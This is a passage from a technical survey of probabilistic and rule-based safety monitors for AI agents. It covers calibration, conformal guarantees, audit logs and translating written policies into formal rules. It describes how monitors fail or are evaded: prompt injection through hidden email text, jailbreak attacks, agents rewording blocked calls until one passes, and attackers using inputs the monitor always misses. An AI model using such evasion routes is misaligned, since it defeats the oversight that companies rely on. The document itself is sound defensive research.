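| no | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 |

The violation probability is 0.75 instead of 1. Changing the two property probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If they are p and q, the probability that exactly one property holds is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals 1 only when one of them is 1 and the other is 0. The monitor would have to report certainty about which property the file has.

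van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove a general version of this. A model with independent facts can satisfy a rule with certainty only if the facts about which it is certain already guarantee the rule, whatever the other facts are. In their example, the red and green lights of a traffic light can't both be on. An independent model that fully satisfies this rule must be certain that red is off or certain that green is off, even if it has no evidence for either. Training that only rewards satisfying the rule therefore pushes the model toward overconfidence.

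Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the bias on the training examples instead, because the 2024 analysis considered only examples that obey the rule. The researchers built a version of the traffic light from handwritten digits, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and trained independent networks in DeepProbLog on pairs that obey the rule and pairs that break it. A pair can break the rule only if both lights are on, so these pairs teach the networks what "on" looks like. The networks learned to read all four combinations correctly. Without the rule-breaking pairs, the bias returned, and the networks reported both lights as off for every image.

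They also tried a network with one output for each of the four combinations, which doesn't assume independence. It did worse than the independent networks. It put most of the probability on the same combination for every pair that obeyed the rule.

Their other argument concerns what a program can express. DeepProbLog can represent any dependence if the programmer adds facts and rules. For the file with exactly one property, a single hidden fact is enough:

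```
0.5::first.
confidential :- first.
credentials :- \+first.
```

Each property now has a probability of 0.5, exactly one of them holds, and an email to an external recipient is a violation with probability 1.

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), the original researchers reply that the traffic-light test has no reasoning shortcut, so it can't show the harm they are worried about. They chose a task with a shortcut, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two handwritten digits is a 1, and 0 otherwise. Reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 leaves all the labels unchanged. An independent network learned to predict the labels in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits with high confidence.

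They also prove that an independent model can express doubt between shortcuts only when the combinations of facts it confuses are exactly those that remain when some facts are fixed and the others are completely open. A monitor that knows a file is confidential but can't tell whether it also contains credentials meets this condition, while one that can't tell "confidential only" from "credentials only" doesn't.

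The table compares four of their networks on both tasks. The joint network predicts a probability for every combination, and the sequential one predicts the first digit and then the second given the first. The standard loss rewards only correct labels, while the uniform loss also trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all combinations that fit the label. All four predicted over 99% of the labels correctly on both tasks.

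| Network and loss | Traffic lights: digits correct | Traffic lights: ECE for digits | Exactly one: ECE for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard | 99.9% | 0.2% | 55% |
| Joint, uniform | 75.7% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Sequential, standard | 99.9% | 0.1% | 55% |
| Sequential, uniform | 88.8% | 15% | 10% |

With the standard loss, the sequential network was as overconfident as the independent one, so dropping independence was not enough by itself. The uniform loss reduced overconfidence on the task with a shortcut but made digit predictions less accurate on the task without one. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed sequential network can handle both tasks. But it needed a different loss for each, so a developer would have to know in advance whether a task has shortcuts.

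The two sides mostly answer different questions. Van Krieken and colleagues prove limits on what a fixed set of independent facts can represent. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires show that training can find the right facts when the examples determine them, and that a larger program can represent the missing dependence between facts. Each side accepts much of the other's case. The 2025 reply agrees that extra facts can represent this dependence, but points out that the programs in common benchmarks don't contain them. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires agree that reasoning shortcuts exist. In practice, somebody still has to know that two facts are linked before adding the hidden fact that links them.

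When a monitor has learned its predicates through the rules, a confident score for a predicate is weak evidence that the predicate is true. Training rewards certainty about the verdict, and a model that treats the facts as independent often can't become certain about the verdict without also becoming certain about the facts. A score of 0.99 for "credentials" may therefore reflect only the training run's random initialization.

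A prompted language model is not under this pressure and may well give each property 0.5. The error then appears in the verdict, which is 0.75 instead of 1. A developer can avoid this by asking the model one question with four answers (neither, only confidential, only credentials, or both) and giving the rule engine the probabilities of all four. The number of answers doubles with each added predicate, so this is practical only for a few predicates that describe the same thing.

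### Labels on predicates and cheaper remedies

Ten labelled files that each have exactly one of the two properties would expose a swapped model, because it gets both properties wrong on every such file.

Without labels, a developer can train several copies of the model from different starting points and compare their readings. If each copy had a 55% chance of learning the swap, as in the experiment with 20 runs, five copies would all agree only about 7% of the time. But agreement doesn't prove that the readings are correct, because every copy might learn the same shortcut. A pure swap is easy to repair by exchanging the two names, but Marconato and colleagues point out that renaming can't help if the model has merged several meanings into one.

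Preventing every shortcut is harder. The table applies the main remedies from their overview to the email monitor.

| Remedy | In the email example | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on predicates | Reviewers mark whether each file is confidential and whether it contains credentials | Expensive, and may require examples of every combination |
| Prototypes | The model compares each file with a few labelled examples | Works only if files with the same property look similar to the model |
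| An extra rule | "A published file is never confidential" | Somebody has to find a true rule that separates the predicates |
| A second task | The model also predicts whether IT must reset a password | Needs labels for the second task |
| Separate networks | One network sees the address and another sees the file | Can't separate two facts about the same file |
| Reconstruction | The model has to rebuild its input from the facts | Prevents merging but not swapping, and is impractical for complex inputs |

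The extra rule works because it turns some verdicts into labels for a predicate. If reviewers marked an email with a published file as a violation, credentials must be the reason. This takes little effort when such a rule exists, but Marconato and colleagues list no benchmark results for it.

A second task helps only if it distinguishes the correct reading from the shortcuts. In the example with the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also predicting which digit is larger rules out some shortcuts but leaves others. Also predicting the product rules out most of them, but a model could still swap 4 with 5 or 3 with 2. Only predicting the sum, the product and the comparison together rules out every shortcut.

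They conclude that extra labels are generally an effective but expensive remedy, and that the cheaper remedies that don't use them are unreliable. Even labels on predicates did not prevent every shortcut on the dashcam images. A company could reduce the cost by having a large language model label the files, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models can get even basic concepts wrong. If the model applies the label "confidential" incorrectly, the monitor will learn to make the same errors.

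A developer can check how much a remedy would achieve before training anything. The tool countrss translates the rules, the available labels and the combinations of facts in the data into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to possible readings. Counting those solutions is model counting again, so the tool approximates the number. It also assumes that the network processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large.

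For the email policy, the most useful files to label are those with exactly one of the two properties. A correct model and one that swaps the two properties give the same output for a file that is confidential and also contains credentials, so labeling such files, however many, would not show which model the company has.

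## Can data on past outcomes correct or guarantee the final probability?

A company can use reviewers' verdicts to check whether the monitor's final probability is right, even though it can't use them to tell whether a model has learned the right meaning of "confidential". After a few months of use, the company may have thousands of emails for which it knows both the violation probability and whether the email broke the policy. It can use these records to correct later probabilities or to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

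### Correcting the output of the rules

The simplest correction groups past emails by score. If the rules gave about 0.46 to 200 past emails and 30 of them were violations, the monitor reports 0.15 for the next email with that score. With fewer records, a developer can fit a curve with two parameters, a and b:

$$\operatorname{log\text{-}odds}(\text{corrected}) = a + b \times \operatorname{log\text{-}odds}(\text{original})$$

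Temperature scaling of a single predicate changes only b, so it can't correct a general lean toward "violation" or "permitted". The constant a can.

Correcting the final probability with data on past outcomes removes some errors that remain even when the probability of every fact is calibrated. In the company where employees send confidential files only to outside lawyers, the rules give each email a 0.25 probability of being a violation, but half of the emails are violations. The correction raises 0.25 to 0.5 without anyone having to find out why the rules were wrong.

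However, the corrected probability no longer follows from the rules. The rules gave the email 0.46 because its recipient is external with probability 0.5 and an external recipient makes a violation 0.92 probable (0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46). Suppose the curve turns 0.46 into 0.15 and 0.92 into 0.60. The same calculation then gives 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, not 0.15. The difference may arise because only a quarter of such recipients are really external, but the curve contains no information about that. An auditor who wants to know why the email got 0.15 learns only that 15% of past emails with the same score were violations.

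The curve also gives the same result to emails that have the same score for different reasons. One email may score 0.46 because the recipient is unclear, and another because the recipient is certainly external and the file may be confidential. If the two kinds are equally common, and 5% of the first and 25% of the second are violations, the curve gives both a probability of 0.15. That is calibrated overall, but too high for the first kind and too low for the second. A developer could instead fit a model to the probabilities of the facts, as Ruchkin and colleagues did with logistic regression, but such a model replaces the rules.

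### The same score where violations are rare

A correction fitted on a test set can be badly wrong in ordinary use if violations are much rarer there. Suppose half of the actions in a test set are violations, and a score of 0.9 is calibrated, so actions with that score include nine violations for every harmless action. If only 1% of the agent's actions in ordinary use are violations, the ratio of harmless actions to violations is 99 times as high as in the test set. Actions with a score of 0.9 then include 99 harmless actions for every nine violations, so the probability of a violation is 9/108, or about 0.08.

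If π is the share of violations in the test set and π′ the share in real use, the general correction is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A monitor that blocks above 0.1 should therefore allow this action, despite its score of 0.9. It should block only actions that score at least 0.92 on the test set's scale.

The correction depends on knowing the real share of violations. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen actions and find 10 violations, the 95% confidence interval for the share is 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected probability could then be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.14, which isn't precise enough to tell whether it is above a threshold of 0.1.

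It also assumes that violations get the same range of scores in the test as in real use, and that harmless actions do too. This may be false if the test violations are deliberate attacks and most real ones are accidents. Records from the agent's own work avoid this problem, but they contain few violations.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of possible verdicts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, describe the standard method, which works as follows for the email monitor:

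1. Collect n labelled emails that played no part in building the monitor, and choose an acceptable error rate α.
2. For each email, calculate how badly the correct verdict fits the monitor's output. A common measure is 1 minus the probability that the monitor gave to that verdict.
3. Sort these values from lowest to highest, and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new email, keep every verdict whose value is at most q.

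With 99 labelled emails and α = 10%, q is the 90th value. Suppose q is 0.7. An email with a violation probability of 0.46 has a value of 0.54 for "violation" and 0.46 for "permitted". Both are below 0.7, so the monitor keeps both verdicts and could send the email to a person. If the violation probability is 0.92, "permitted" has a value of 0.92, which is above 0.7, so only "violation" remains.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. The new email's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, and has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general,

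$$P\big(\text{the correct verdict is in the set}\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This holds even if the monitor's probabilities are badly calibrated, so it would also work with the scores from R²-Guard. Poor scores only make the sets larger or less useful.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of labelled cases and possible new cases, not the probability that the prediction set for one particular email contains the right verdict. Suppose 90% of a company's emails are routine and their prediction sets always contain the right verdict, while the other 10% go to lawyers and their sets never do. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't help anyone reviewing an email to a lawyer.

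The problem is worse when violations are rare. If 1% of emails are violations, a monitor that always outputs "permitted" is right 99% of the time but misses every violation. To limit missed violations, the developer has to calibrate on past violations alone.

### Limiting the share of missed violations

Conformal risk control applies the same idea to a blocking threshold. The developer chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

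$$\frac{\text{missed violations among the } n \text{ labelled cases} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 199 past violations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine of them, because the calculation counts the new case as an extra miss and (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. Because of that extra miss, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 past violations, even if the monitor catches all of them. If 1% of actions are violations, reviewers have to check about 9,900 randomly chosen actions to find that many.

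*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* distinguishes this guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets, from a stronger one that holds for all but a small share δ of them. With δ = 5%, the stronger guarantee that a monitor misses at most 1% of violations requires 299 past violations, even if the monitor caught all of them. Finding that many would take about 29,900 reviewed actions if one action in 100 is a violation.

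The developer also has to choose which cases to count. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that pays an invoice after hidden text in an email has replaced the account number. The payment has several fields, and most are harmless. In their tests, about 12% of all fields were target fields, such as recipients and accounts. A limit of 1% on manipulated fields overall could therefore permit about 8% of target fields to be manipulated. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the measured rate was only 2.9%, but the monitor let through every attacked target field.

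Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field. With a limit of 1%, this let through manipulated values in at most 0.3% of target fields across six language models, while methods with one threshold for all fields let them through in up to 21.2%. But the agent's measured usefulness fell to between 9% and 15%. These results also relied on a detector that compared each field with the attacker's text, which a real monitor couldn't access.

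The calibration sets contained at most 22 credential fields, too few for a separate guarantee. The lowest limit the method could guarantee for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The method pools such rare types, which brings back some of the averaging it was meant to avoid.

Rahman and colleagues' main measure also counts fields that nobody attacked. This made little difference in their tests, where between 85% and 94% of the target fields were attacked. But if only 1% were attacked, a monitor that let every attack through would still have missed attacks in only 1% of fields. They point out that calibrating on attacked fields alone gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

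The choice of unit affects false alarms too. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 39% of harmless runs with 50 actions. To limit the share of harmless runs interrupted, a developer should calibrate on whole runs, using the highest score in each. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists the choice of unit among the things evaluators must justify before their results can support a claim about alarms.

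A limit on false alarms doesn't limit missed violations. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports on CRC Monitor, a method by Mona Schirmer, Metod Jazbec and colleagues that stops a language model when its latest safety score falls below a calibrated threshold. With false alarms limited to 20%, it caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs on one dataset but only 32% on another. A competing method that uses the history of scores caught 54% on the second dataset but raised the alarm later.

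Some monitors return only "yes" or "no" and have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead searches for a prompt that blocks as little harmless traffic as possible, among those whose rate of missed attacks is certified to be below a chosen limit. Testing more prompts makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. If 20 bad prompts each have an independent 5% chance of passing the test, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes *Learn-Then-Test*, a procedure that corrects for the number of candidates.

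### Adding rules to conformal prediction

The methods described so far use only the monitor's final score. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel et al., 2024) uses rules to make conformal prediction more resistant to manipulated images. One network classifies the image, and others detect features such as shape and colour. *COLEP* then corrects the first network's answer with weighted rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon", using probabilistic circuits and a formula much like R²-Guard's.

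Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a speed-limit sign so that the main network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, while the shape network gives "octagon" a probability of 0. With the rule weight of 1.5 from the experiments, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1\,e^{1.5}+0.9} \approx 0.67$$

To guarantee coverage under attack, COLEP proceeds in three steps:

1. It adds random noise to the image many times (100,000 in the experiments) to calculate how far any change up to a given size could move each network's probability.
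2. It carries these ranges through the circuits to get a range for the corrected probability.
3. It uses the worst value in that range when it calibrates the conformal sets.

The resulting sets contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, even after any change up to that size. Kang and colleagues tested this with a target of 90% on traffic signs (28 rules), ordinary objects (30 rules) and animals (187 rules). When an attack changed the images by up to 0.25, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, coverage fell below 90% with ordinary conformal prediction but stayed above it with COLEP. They also calculated the worst-case coverage of sets calibrated without step 3. It was higher than for an earlier method without rules, and much higher when the permitted change was 0.5.

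These changes are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total change of 0.25 spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image changes each value by about one brightness level. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who paraphrases a document, and neither do Manginas and colleagues' bounds.

Bortolotti and colleagues instead use rules to make the sets of facts and verdicts agree. Their method, COCOCO, builds one conformal set for each. It then removes any verdict that no remaining combination of facts implies, and any combination that implies none of the remaining verdicts, and one pass is always enough. Suppose the recipient is certainly external, the verdict set contains only "violation", and the fact set contains "confidential only" and "neither confidential nor credentials". The method removes the second combination because it would make the email permitted.

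Suppose the verdict set misses the correct verdict with probability at most α, and the fact set misses the correct facts with probability at most β. If the rules correctly link facts and verdicts, each revised set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α − β. With two 90% sets, the guarantee is therefore only 80%. The table shows DeepProbLog's fact sets before and after the revision, for a 90% target.

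| Dataset | Combinations in the set | Sets with the correct combination |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 → 2.9 | 91% → 83% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 → 53.5 | 90% → 83% |
| Objects with visual attributes | 6.3 → 5.9 | 92% → 84% |
| Pairs of digits, learned without fact labels | 100 → 12.1 | 100% → 90% |

The smaller sets are easier to read but miss the correct facts more often, and a set with 53 combinations is still of little use to a reviewer. On the digits, DeepProbLog had probably learned a reasoning shortcut. Before the revision, the set contained all 100 possible pairs, which would warn a developer not to trust the model's confident readings. This warning was possible only because the calibration data had labels for the facts.

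In the dataset of objects, two pairs of classes had identical attributes, so the rules couldn't tell a dog from a horse, for example. This lowered the guarantee for the verdict to 62%, although the observed figure was 89%. A variant of the method lets the user limit the size of the sets and then calculates the guarantee. For the X-rays, the guarantee was 82% with at most two verdicts (91% observed) and 77% with at most five combinations of facts (89% observed).

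### Two systems called ProbGuard

Other researchers estimate risk by observing what happens next, as in two unrelated systems named ProbGuard. One predicts an agent's future actions from past runs, and the other predicts how a half-written reply will end.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) takes the same approach as Pro2Guard. It describes each moment of a run by a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and builds a Markov chain by counting how often the agent moves from one combination to another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off and turned it on in 31 of 184 moves, so that move has a probability of about 0.17.

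The chain then gives the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state. Suppose an agent is drafting an email with confidential text. At each step it sends the email outside the company with probability 0.1, finishes safely with probability 0.4, and otherwise continues drafting. The violation probability h satisfies h = 0.1 + 0.5h, so h = 0.2. The monitor intervenes if the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

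Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. In seven simulated driving scenarios, the monitor warned before every violation. When it was set to warn at a safety probability below 0.3, there were no false alarms in the safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The false-alarm rate was 75% with a threshold of 0.5 and 100% with a threshold of 0.7.

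They describe the probabilities as "well-calibrated" but report neither an ECE nor a Brier score, and the false alarms give reason to doubt the claim. If the probabilities were calibrated, warnings issued at a threshold of 0.5 would be right at least half the time. A monitor that warns in every unsafe run and in 75% of safe ones can only achieve this if at least 43% of all runs end in a violation, which is a much higher rate than in ordinary driving.

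The system was also tested on household tasks in a simulator, where an agent without a monitor ended up in an unsafe state in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%:

| Response when the safety probability is below 0.9 | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Thirty runs are too few for rare violations. Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. For household tasks, they also add one imaginary observation to every possible move, so that unseen moves don't get a probability of zero. If an agent has left a state 30 times and never taken one of two possible moves, that move gets a probability of 1/32. Over 20 visits to the state, the estimated chance that the agent takes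 that move at least once is 47%.

The second ProbGuard, by Huang and colleagues, learns from the 16 sampled endings of each half-written reply. Its input is the probabilities that the protected model gives to the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first steps. These show which words the model might have written as well as those it did.

Huang and colleagues did measure calibration, comparing their system with 13 others on three language models and three datasets. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight, with an ECE between 0.7% and 9.9%. However, the task favoured their system because they had trained it to predict sampled endings, while many of the others judge existing text.

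Their Brier score compares each prediction with the share of the 16 endings that a judge model rated unsafe, instead of with a single outcome as the usual score does. If half of all possible endings are unsafe, a perfect prediction of 0.5 has an average score of 0.25 by the usual measure but about 0.016 by theirs.

The judge's mistakes matter most when harm is rare. On one test set, it rated 5.8% of safe replies and 94.4% of unsafe replies as unsafe. At those rates, if 1% of a reply's possible endings were unsafe, the judge would rate about 7% of them unsafe. A system that predicted the judge's ratings perfectly would therefore overstate the risk about sevenfold.

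In tests with six jailbreak attacks on the model Qwen3-8B, stopping replies after ten tokens reduced the average success rate from 54% to 0.8% on one set of harmful prompts and from 38% to 0.7% on another. These tests contained no harmless prompts, so they don't show how many ordinary replies the system would stop.

### Estimating whether a verdict is correct

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a language model's verdict is correct. The language model judges whether a robot's plan follows a rule and explains its verdict. A small network turns the plan and the explanation into a point in a ten-dimensional space. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues trained this network on 400 plans that a formal verification program had checked, to separate the language model's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

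For a new plan, RepV finds the nearer of the two cluster centres and measures the distance d to it. It then uses another 400 checked plans to calculate

$$P(\text{the point belongs to that cluster} \mid \text{its distance is at most } d)$$

RepV's probability is an average over all points at least as close to the centre as the new one, including much easier cases. Suppose 100 points are within distance d of the centre, the nearest 90 all belong to the cluster, and only 7 of the outermost 10 do. RepV would report 0.97 for a new point at distance d, although only 70% of similar points belong to the cluster.

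In RepV's main example, the language model classified a plan as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". RepV reversed this classification, with a stated 97.1% chance that the plan complied, and a formal check confirmed that it did. But the plan was almost equally close to the two centres, at distances of 1.25 and 1.10, so it looks more like a borderline case than a 97% certain one.

RepV was right at least 95% of the time in a driving simulator and on a similar ground robot, and at least 90% of the time on a legged robot and a drone with new rules. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues don't report whether plans given a 97% probability were right 97% of the time.

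### Setting a threshold in shadow mode

A developer can collect realistic data by running a monitor in shadow mode, in which it records its scores but blocks nothing. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* for scripts that automate recurring computer tasks. Before each action that changes something, a model takes the screen as input and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the action should run now. The score is the probability of "no", calculated from the token probabilities of the two answers, as in PL-Guard.

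They treat every action in a successful run as correct, and choose the lowest threshold θ that keeps wrong blocks within a limit ε:

$$\theta^{*} = \min\{\theta : \text{share of successful runs with at least one block} \le \epsilon\}$$

This limits interruptions per run, which is what a user notices. But the rule has no correction for a small sample. The labels also record only whether the task succeeded. An agent can complete a task by emailing a confidential file to the wrong person, and this method would count that email as correct. A monitor for policy violations needs reviewers to label the actions.

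At a threshold of 0.78, one model wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs, and another between 9.4% and 25%. Suh and colleagues then started the scripts from unexpected states, such as a closed document or an open dialog box. The first model let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have blocked, and the second let through 6. For the first model, a threshold that caused few interruptions thus gave little protection when the environment changed.

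Shadow mode is best suited to a new monitor, because it lets real violations go ahead. Once the monitor starts blocking, the company no longer sees what the blocked actions would have done. Reviewers therefore have to keep labelling a sample of blocked actions, or the records will contain only actions the monitor classified as safe.

### New agents, new rules and attackers

A new agent can invalidate all of these results, since it may make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues claim a guarantee only for cases that resemble the calibration data or after recalibration. Their error rates stayed within the limits under all eight changed conditions they tested with fixed thresholds, but they treat this only as an observation about those tests. The first ProbGuard's chain describes one agent's behavior, so a company would have to learn a new chain after switching models.

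The monitor can change the agent's behaviour. An agent that is told why a call was blocked may reword the call and try again. If the monitor misses 5% of violations per attempt and each rewording is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 40%.

When the company changes its policy, old verdicts may no longer be right. If it adds the exception for its outside law firm, some emails that reviewers marked as violations are now permitted. Labels on facts last longer. If the records include which files were confidential and who received them, a program can apply the new rules to the old emails and produce new verdicts for recalibration. Similarly, the first ProbGuard can reuse its chain for a new rule with the same predicates, while the second would need a new judge and new training. RepV accepts new rules in ordinary language, but its calibration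 set contains only the old ones.

A conformal limit on missed violations assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, and an attacker breaks that assumption on purpose. If the attacker uses only a file format that the monitor always misses, the limit no longer holds, and neither does the Clopper–Pearson bound on a detector's miss rate.

COLEP accounts for an attacker, but only one who makes small changes to an image. Rahman and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who tries several prompts and uses the one that is hardest to detect, but their guarantee covers such attacks only if the calibration data contains them. A company can add simulated attacks to its records and calibrate on them separately, but the resulting limit applies only to attacks like the ones it simulated.

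## Can an auditor check how the probability was reached?

Suppose the monitor blocked the email, and the employee who wanted it sent complains. Past outcomes can show how often emails with a score near 0.46 break the policy. But an auditor who has to decide whether this verdict was a mistake needs to know how the monitor arrived at it. There are four things to check:

1. Does the formal policy mean the same as the written one?
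2. Did the monitor judge the facts about the recipient and the file correctly?
3. Does 0.46 follow from the rules and the probabilities of the facts?
4. Did the monitor take the action that 0.46 called for?

Current tools can prove that the calculation is correct and confirm that the decision followed from it. They catch some errors in the formal policy but miss many others. They can verify facts that come from company records, but they don't explain why a neural model gave a file a score of 0.8.

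### What the log has to contain

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a record that stores, for every step, the agent, its earlier steps, the proposed action, the surrounding state, the violation value and the decision. To check the value itself, an auditor also needs the inputs to the calculation. A full entry for the email could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
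| Action | Send `clients.xlsx` to an address at a joint venture, with a copy of the file |
| Policy | Version 7, with the paragraph of the written policy behind each of the two rules |
| External | 0.5, from a language model, because the address was not on the company's list |
| Confidential | 0.8, from token scores of 0.72 for "True" and 0.18 for "False" |
| Credentials | 0.6, from the same model with a different question |
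| Model | Exact version, full prompts and any correction of the scores |
| Assumption | The three facts are independent |
| Calculation | 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.46, with the identifier of the compiled circuit |
| Correction of the result | None |
| Decision | 0.46 is above the threshold of 0.1, so block |
| Outcome | Email not sent, no human override |

The log must preserve the evidence as it was at the time of the decision. If somebody later adds the joint venture to the address list, a new lookup will give a different answer. LeanGuard, the monitor that checks tool calls against rules in Lean, stores the facts behind each past call so that later tool output can't replace them. When Sankar and colleagues replayed its logs, they reproduced all 7,720 decisions.

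A monitor with neural judgments can replay everything after the grounding step in the same way. Running the language model again may give a different score, especially if the provider has replaced the model, so the log must contain the original scores. It must also contain the files or a way to retrieve them, which makes the log a store of confidential data that needs protection.

*PolicyLLM*, a system that checks a language model's output against company policy, writes its decisions to a hash-chained log. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so an auditor can detect a change to an old entry but can't tell from the chain whether the entry was correct when it was written. Someone who controls the whole log could hide a change by recomputing the codes, unless the auditor has a copy of a recent one.

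### Does the formal policy match the written one?

If a policy depends on three facts, an auditor can list all eight combinations of true and false and ask the policy's owner which ones should be violations. Larger policies have too many combinations to check this way. Language models also increasingly write the formal rules.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, measured how often such translations are right. They used Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what with which data. One of their requirements says that finance managers can make payments only in business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is using the corporate network. The correct condition is

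$$\text{manager} \wedge \text{business hours} \wedge (\text{approved} \vee \text{network})$$

It is tempting to write the exception as a separate rule:

$$(\text{manager} \wedge \text{business hours} \wedge \text{approved}) \vee (\text{manager} \wedge \text{network})$$

This version is valid Cedar, but it lets a manager on the corporate network issue payments at midnight.

Zhou and colleagues tested 375 requirements. For each one, a program checked whether the generated policy permitted nothing beyond a stated limit, permitted everything it had to, and left each task possible. The models had one attempt and got no feedback.

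| Model | Valid Cedar | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained for this task | 99.7% | 48.0% |

The policies from the two frontier models passed more than 70% of the individual checks on average, so a wrong policy often still passed most of them, which makes the error harder to notice. Training helped much more when every requirement came from one organisation with a fixed vocabulary. After about a thousand examples, the model solved nearly all new combinations of requirements.

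The difficulty seems to come from how conditions and exceptions interact. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model translated one policy sentence in five runs, and all five final rules passed six hidden test cases.

"Correct" in these results means that the policy passed the automatic checks that the system AutoCedar generated. If AutoCedar misread a requirement, a policy with the same misreading would pass. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that existing collections of written requirements don't come with reference policies, and adds 200 test cases that do.

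Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a pipeline that turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar:

1. A program derives the permitted vocabulary from the tool descriptions.
2. A language model writes candidate rules.
3. Cedar's own software checks the rules for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
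4. Another language model judges whether the rules match the original text.
5. The first model revises the rules in response to both reviews.

Each rule is labeled with its source, such as a paragraph of the policy, so a reviewer can compare the two. Mondl and colleagues applied the pipeline to an 88-rule policy for agents that use medical records. Other researchers had already coded 23 of those rules by hand, and the agent was run 300 times on ordinary tasks with these hand-coded rules in force. The pipeline's Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of those runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record.

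Mondl and colleagues attribute the extra blocks to wider coverage of the policy. This is plausible, since the two most active rules require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before changing a record. But Mondl and colleagues don't report how many rules were mistranslated, and mistranslations that made rules too strict would also raise the block rate.

PolicyLLM also translates written policies into decision graphs, which it checks with Z3, a program that solves logical constraints. On a compliance benchmark it scored best of ten methods, but it missed 28% of what it should have found (recall 0.72), and 23% of what it did find was wrong (precision 0.77). Z3 can find a contradiction between two rules, but it can't detect that PolicyLLM mistranslated both in the same way.

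### Human review and its limits

In PolicyLLM, compliance teams write the rules that the system translates. For LeanGuard, a language model drafted the formal rules and people corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. Sankar and colleagues note that their proofs don't catch errors or omissions made at this stage. Two of the rules are stricter than the written policy, and those two alone stopped 164 tool calls.

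Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites an agreement of 0.84 between two annotators on what type of rule a sentence expresses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some disagreements are only about naming, but others mean that the written policy is ambiguous, which no translation tool can resolve.

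A language model can do a first review. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested this on mathematical statements translated into Lean. The automated review caught 47 of the 57 translations that most human reviewers considered wrong, but also flagged 4 of the 12 they considered right. If it performs similarly on policies, it could help reviewers decide where to look first, but it would miss about one error in six.

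Translating the rules back into ordinary language is another way to look for errors. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) did this with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model formalised each rule, translated it back into English, and formalised that translation. A program then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. Rules that failed had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed.

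However, the check can miss an error made in the first step. If the model wrongly writes the payment exception as a separate rule, the English version will describe that rule accurately, and the second formal version will match the first. Somebody still has to compare the English version with the original policy.

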